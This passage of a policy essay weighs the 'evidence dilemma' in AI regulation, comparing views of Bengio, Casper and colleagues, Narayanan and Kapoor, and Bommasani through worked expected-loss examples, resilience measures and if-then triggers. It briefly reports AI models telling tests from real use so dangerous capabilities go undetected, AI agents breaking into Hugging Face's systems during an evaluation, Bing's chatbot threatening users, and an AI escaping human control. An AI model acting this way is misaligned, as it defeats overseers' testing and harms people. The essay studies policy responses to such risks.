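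The framing also contains an implicit assumption about pace. In the 2025 edition, Bengio writes that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, and on the next page he presents the dilemma as a fact about policymakers' situation. If progress is slow, warnings are more likely to come in time, and at $q = 90\%$ waiting has the lower expected loss in the example for anyone who puts the probability of fast progress below about 53%. An official told that experts disagree about pace should therefore also hear that they disagree about how serious the dilemma is.

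Supporters of the framing can reply that evidence may come late for reasons other than rapid growth. Even if capabilities grew slowly, developers would keep test results to themselves, and models could memorise the answers to public tests. This is a fair point, so $q$ could be low on the gradual view too. But outsiders would have longer to find ways around those obstacles, and the UN panel's definition mentions only the pace of development as the reason that evidence lags.

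### Who benefits from a demand for evidence

Some critics think the dilemma gives too much weight to the case for waiting. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard of evidence can cause delay, and that industries have used it for that purpose. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who thought climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. They present these alongside a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a Californian AI safety bill, and ask readers to guess which is which.

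The striking resemblance does not by itself show that asking for more evidence about AI is unreasonable, because people ask in the same words when a risk really is small. To make that case, critics need to show that the evidence is missing for reasons other than a lack of danger.

Casper and colleagues give reasons to think the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily find a model that insults a group of people but may miss one that describes the group in subtly worse terms. A good record can also mislead when failures are rare and severe. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. A government that weighs only the evidence it has will therefore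 tend to neglect risks that companies hide, that researchers struggle to measure, or that have not happened yet. The evidence could also be biased toward overstating risks, since researchers who worry about AI choose their topics too, though they have much less money than the companies.

Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with process rules, because registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection produce information. They list 15 such policies. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of them fully in place and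 the UK had one, its AI Security Institute.

Opponents of early regulation also have a serious argument. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wants governments to depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with other computer systems. This would prevent governments from regulating AI for dangers that a search engine poses equally. But Casado sets no limit on how long governments should wait, and they may be unable to understand the marginal risk without information that only the developers have.

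Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, took a position between these in 2024. They wrote that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before pursuing "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues found their proposed milestones too vague and complained that five of the authors had not disclosed ties to industry. In 2025, Bommasani and a somewhat larger group published more definite proposals and listed their industry ties. They cited the evidence dilemma and concluded that policymakers "should not remain idle", because policy can help produce evidence sooner. They proposed that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose their safety practices to the public, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats.

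Most of these measures are also on Casper and colleagues' list. The two groups use very different language about evidence, but by mid-2025 they were recommending much the same thing. Both Casper and Bommasani then joined the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report. Its executive summary still presents a choice between acting too early and waiting for conclusive data. The writers could have pointed out, without recommending anything, that some measures involve neither premature action nor waiting.

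In the example, such a policy works by raising $q$. If it raises $q$ by $\Delta$, it saves

$$p\,\Delta\,(L - C)$$

Suppose that registration and monitoring cost 1 and raise the chance of a timely warning from 30% to 70%. For someone who puts the probability of fast progress at 20%, this saves 7.2. Including the cost of monitoring, the total cost of waiting falls from 14.6 to 8.4, which is also lower than the cost of acting now. For someone who puts the probability at 8%, it saves 2.9, and the total falls from 5.8 to 4.0. Both should therefore choose monitoring, although they disagreed about the rule.

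Casper and colleagues call the burden of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the long list of large risks from AI, but the formula shows that it should be compared with how much the paperwork reduces those risks. If nobody in government has the skill to read the reports, $\Delta$ is close to zero and even light paperwork is a waste. Gathering evidence can also be dangerous, since the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were undergoing an evaluation at the time.

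### Preparing for harm instead of predicting it

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the worked example. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they repeat their objection to estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe and add that it is uncertain whether a policy would help or do harm. For instance, limiting powerful AI to a few companies might prevent misuse, or it might leave everyone dependent on a few systems with the same flaws. They also doubt that compromise will help, because some measures that would contain a superintelligence would make ordinary risks worse.

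The lack of reliable probabilities is a good reason not to set policy by putting real numbers into the formula. It is a weaker objection to using the formula to find out what a disagreement is about, which needs no agreed value of $p$. Their point about direction matters more. If a rule could increase the loss, early action looks worse than anything in the table, and a minister should ask about this before probabilities.

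Their alternative is resilience, which means acting before any harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They start with policies they expect to help however AI turns out, such as early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, stronger defences against cyberattacks, and protection for whistleblowers. Their reasoning resembles robust decision-making. They also favour wider access to AI, including through open models, but admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

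Resilience lowers $L$, the size of the loss. If better defences cost 3 and reduced the loss from 100 to 40, waiting at $p = 20\%$ and $q = 30\%$ would cost 9.2 including the defences, slightly less than the rule. At $p = 8\%$, waiting would cost 5.5 with the defences and 5.8 without them, so they would barely be worth buying. Narayanan and Kapoor call such defences "no regret" policies, but someone who thinks the risk is tiny may well regret paying for them.

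Those who hold the fast view object mainly that resilience depends on society getting the chance to recover. Defences that reduce a loss from 100 to 40 are very useful against a series of cyberattacks, but they may do nothing if an AI system escapes human control and works against the people trying to repair the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that scenario speculative, so the disagreement is about which harms are possible, and a better definition of resilience will not settle it.

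Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which argues for resilience over restrictions on what companies can release and discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. One of the essay's objections to extraordinary measures is that they tend to restrict activity "based on anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones", a passage quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes. Waiting for demonstrated harm is a sensible rule of thumb when a government can repair the damage, but when the harm is irreversible, it is the mistake that the evidence dilemma is meant to warn against.

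### Agreeing on triggers instead of dates

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular measure if a particular event occurs. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model without certain safeguards if the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Bommasani and his co-authors recommend protocols of this kind because people who disagree about when evidence will appear can still work together on how to respond to it. People who expect AI to plateau give up little by signing, since they expect never to have to keep the promise, while those who expect explosive growth get a plan in advance.

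Companies already take some precautions without proof of danger. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, though Bengio and colleagues note that most such efforts are voluntary. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Drafting and debating a rule in advance saves time. In the earlier example, if the time horizon doubled every four months, the government had 16 months between the warning and the danger but needed 18 to respond. With the rule already drafted and debated, it might need only three months and would have 13 to spare.

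The plan still fails if nobody notices that the trigger has been reached. If tests miss the dangerous capability for 14 months, the government is late again despite its preparation. If the doubling time is three months, close to the fastest estimate METR has published, the government has only 12 months in total, and detection can't take more than nine of them. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The UN panel adds that developers set their own thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification. A badly chosen trigger may also never be reached. A government that had promised to act when AI scored 75% on the original FrontierMath problems might never have acted, because so many of the benchmark's own answers were wrong.

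One remedy is to set the trigger lower so that it goes off earlier, but this also brings more false alarms. Suppose a lower trigger raises the chance of a timely warning from 30% to 60%, but has a 25% chance of going off needlessly if progress is slow, which would cost the government 10. Somebody who puts the chance of fast progress at 20% expects to save 5.4 and lose 2, so the lower trigger is well worth having. Somebody who puts it at 8% expects to save 2.2 and lose 2.3, and would keep the higher one. They could agree on the measure itself and still disagree about when it should take effect, because they disagree about how likely fast progress is.

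Knowing how long it takes to detect a dangerous capability would help most in settling that argument. Bengio says researchers broadly agree that progress would help on a list of questions, including which thresholds are sensible. But a threshold's usefulness depends on how well tests can show whether a model has crossed it. For each dangerous capability found so far, an assessment could report how many months passed between the release of the first model that had it and the first published evidence of it. A government could then compare that delay with the time it needs to act.
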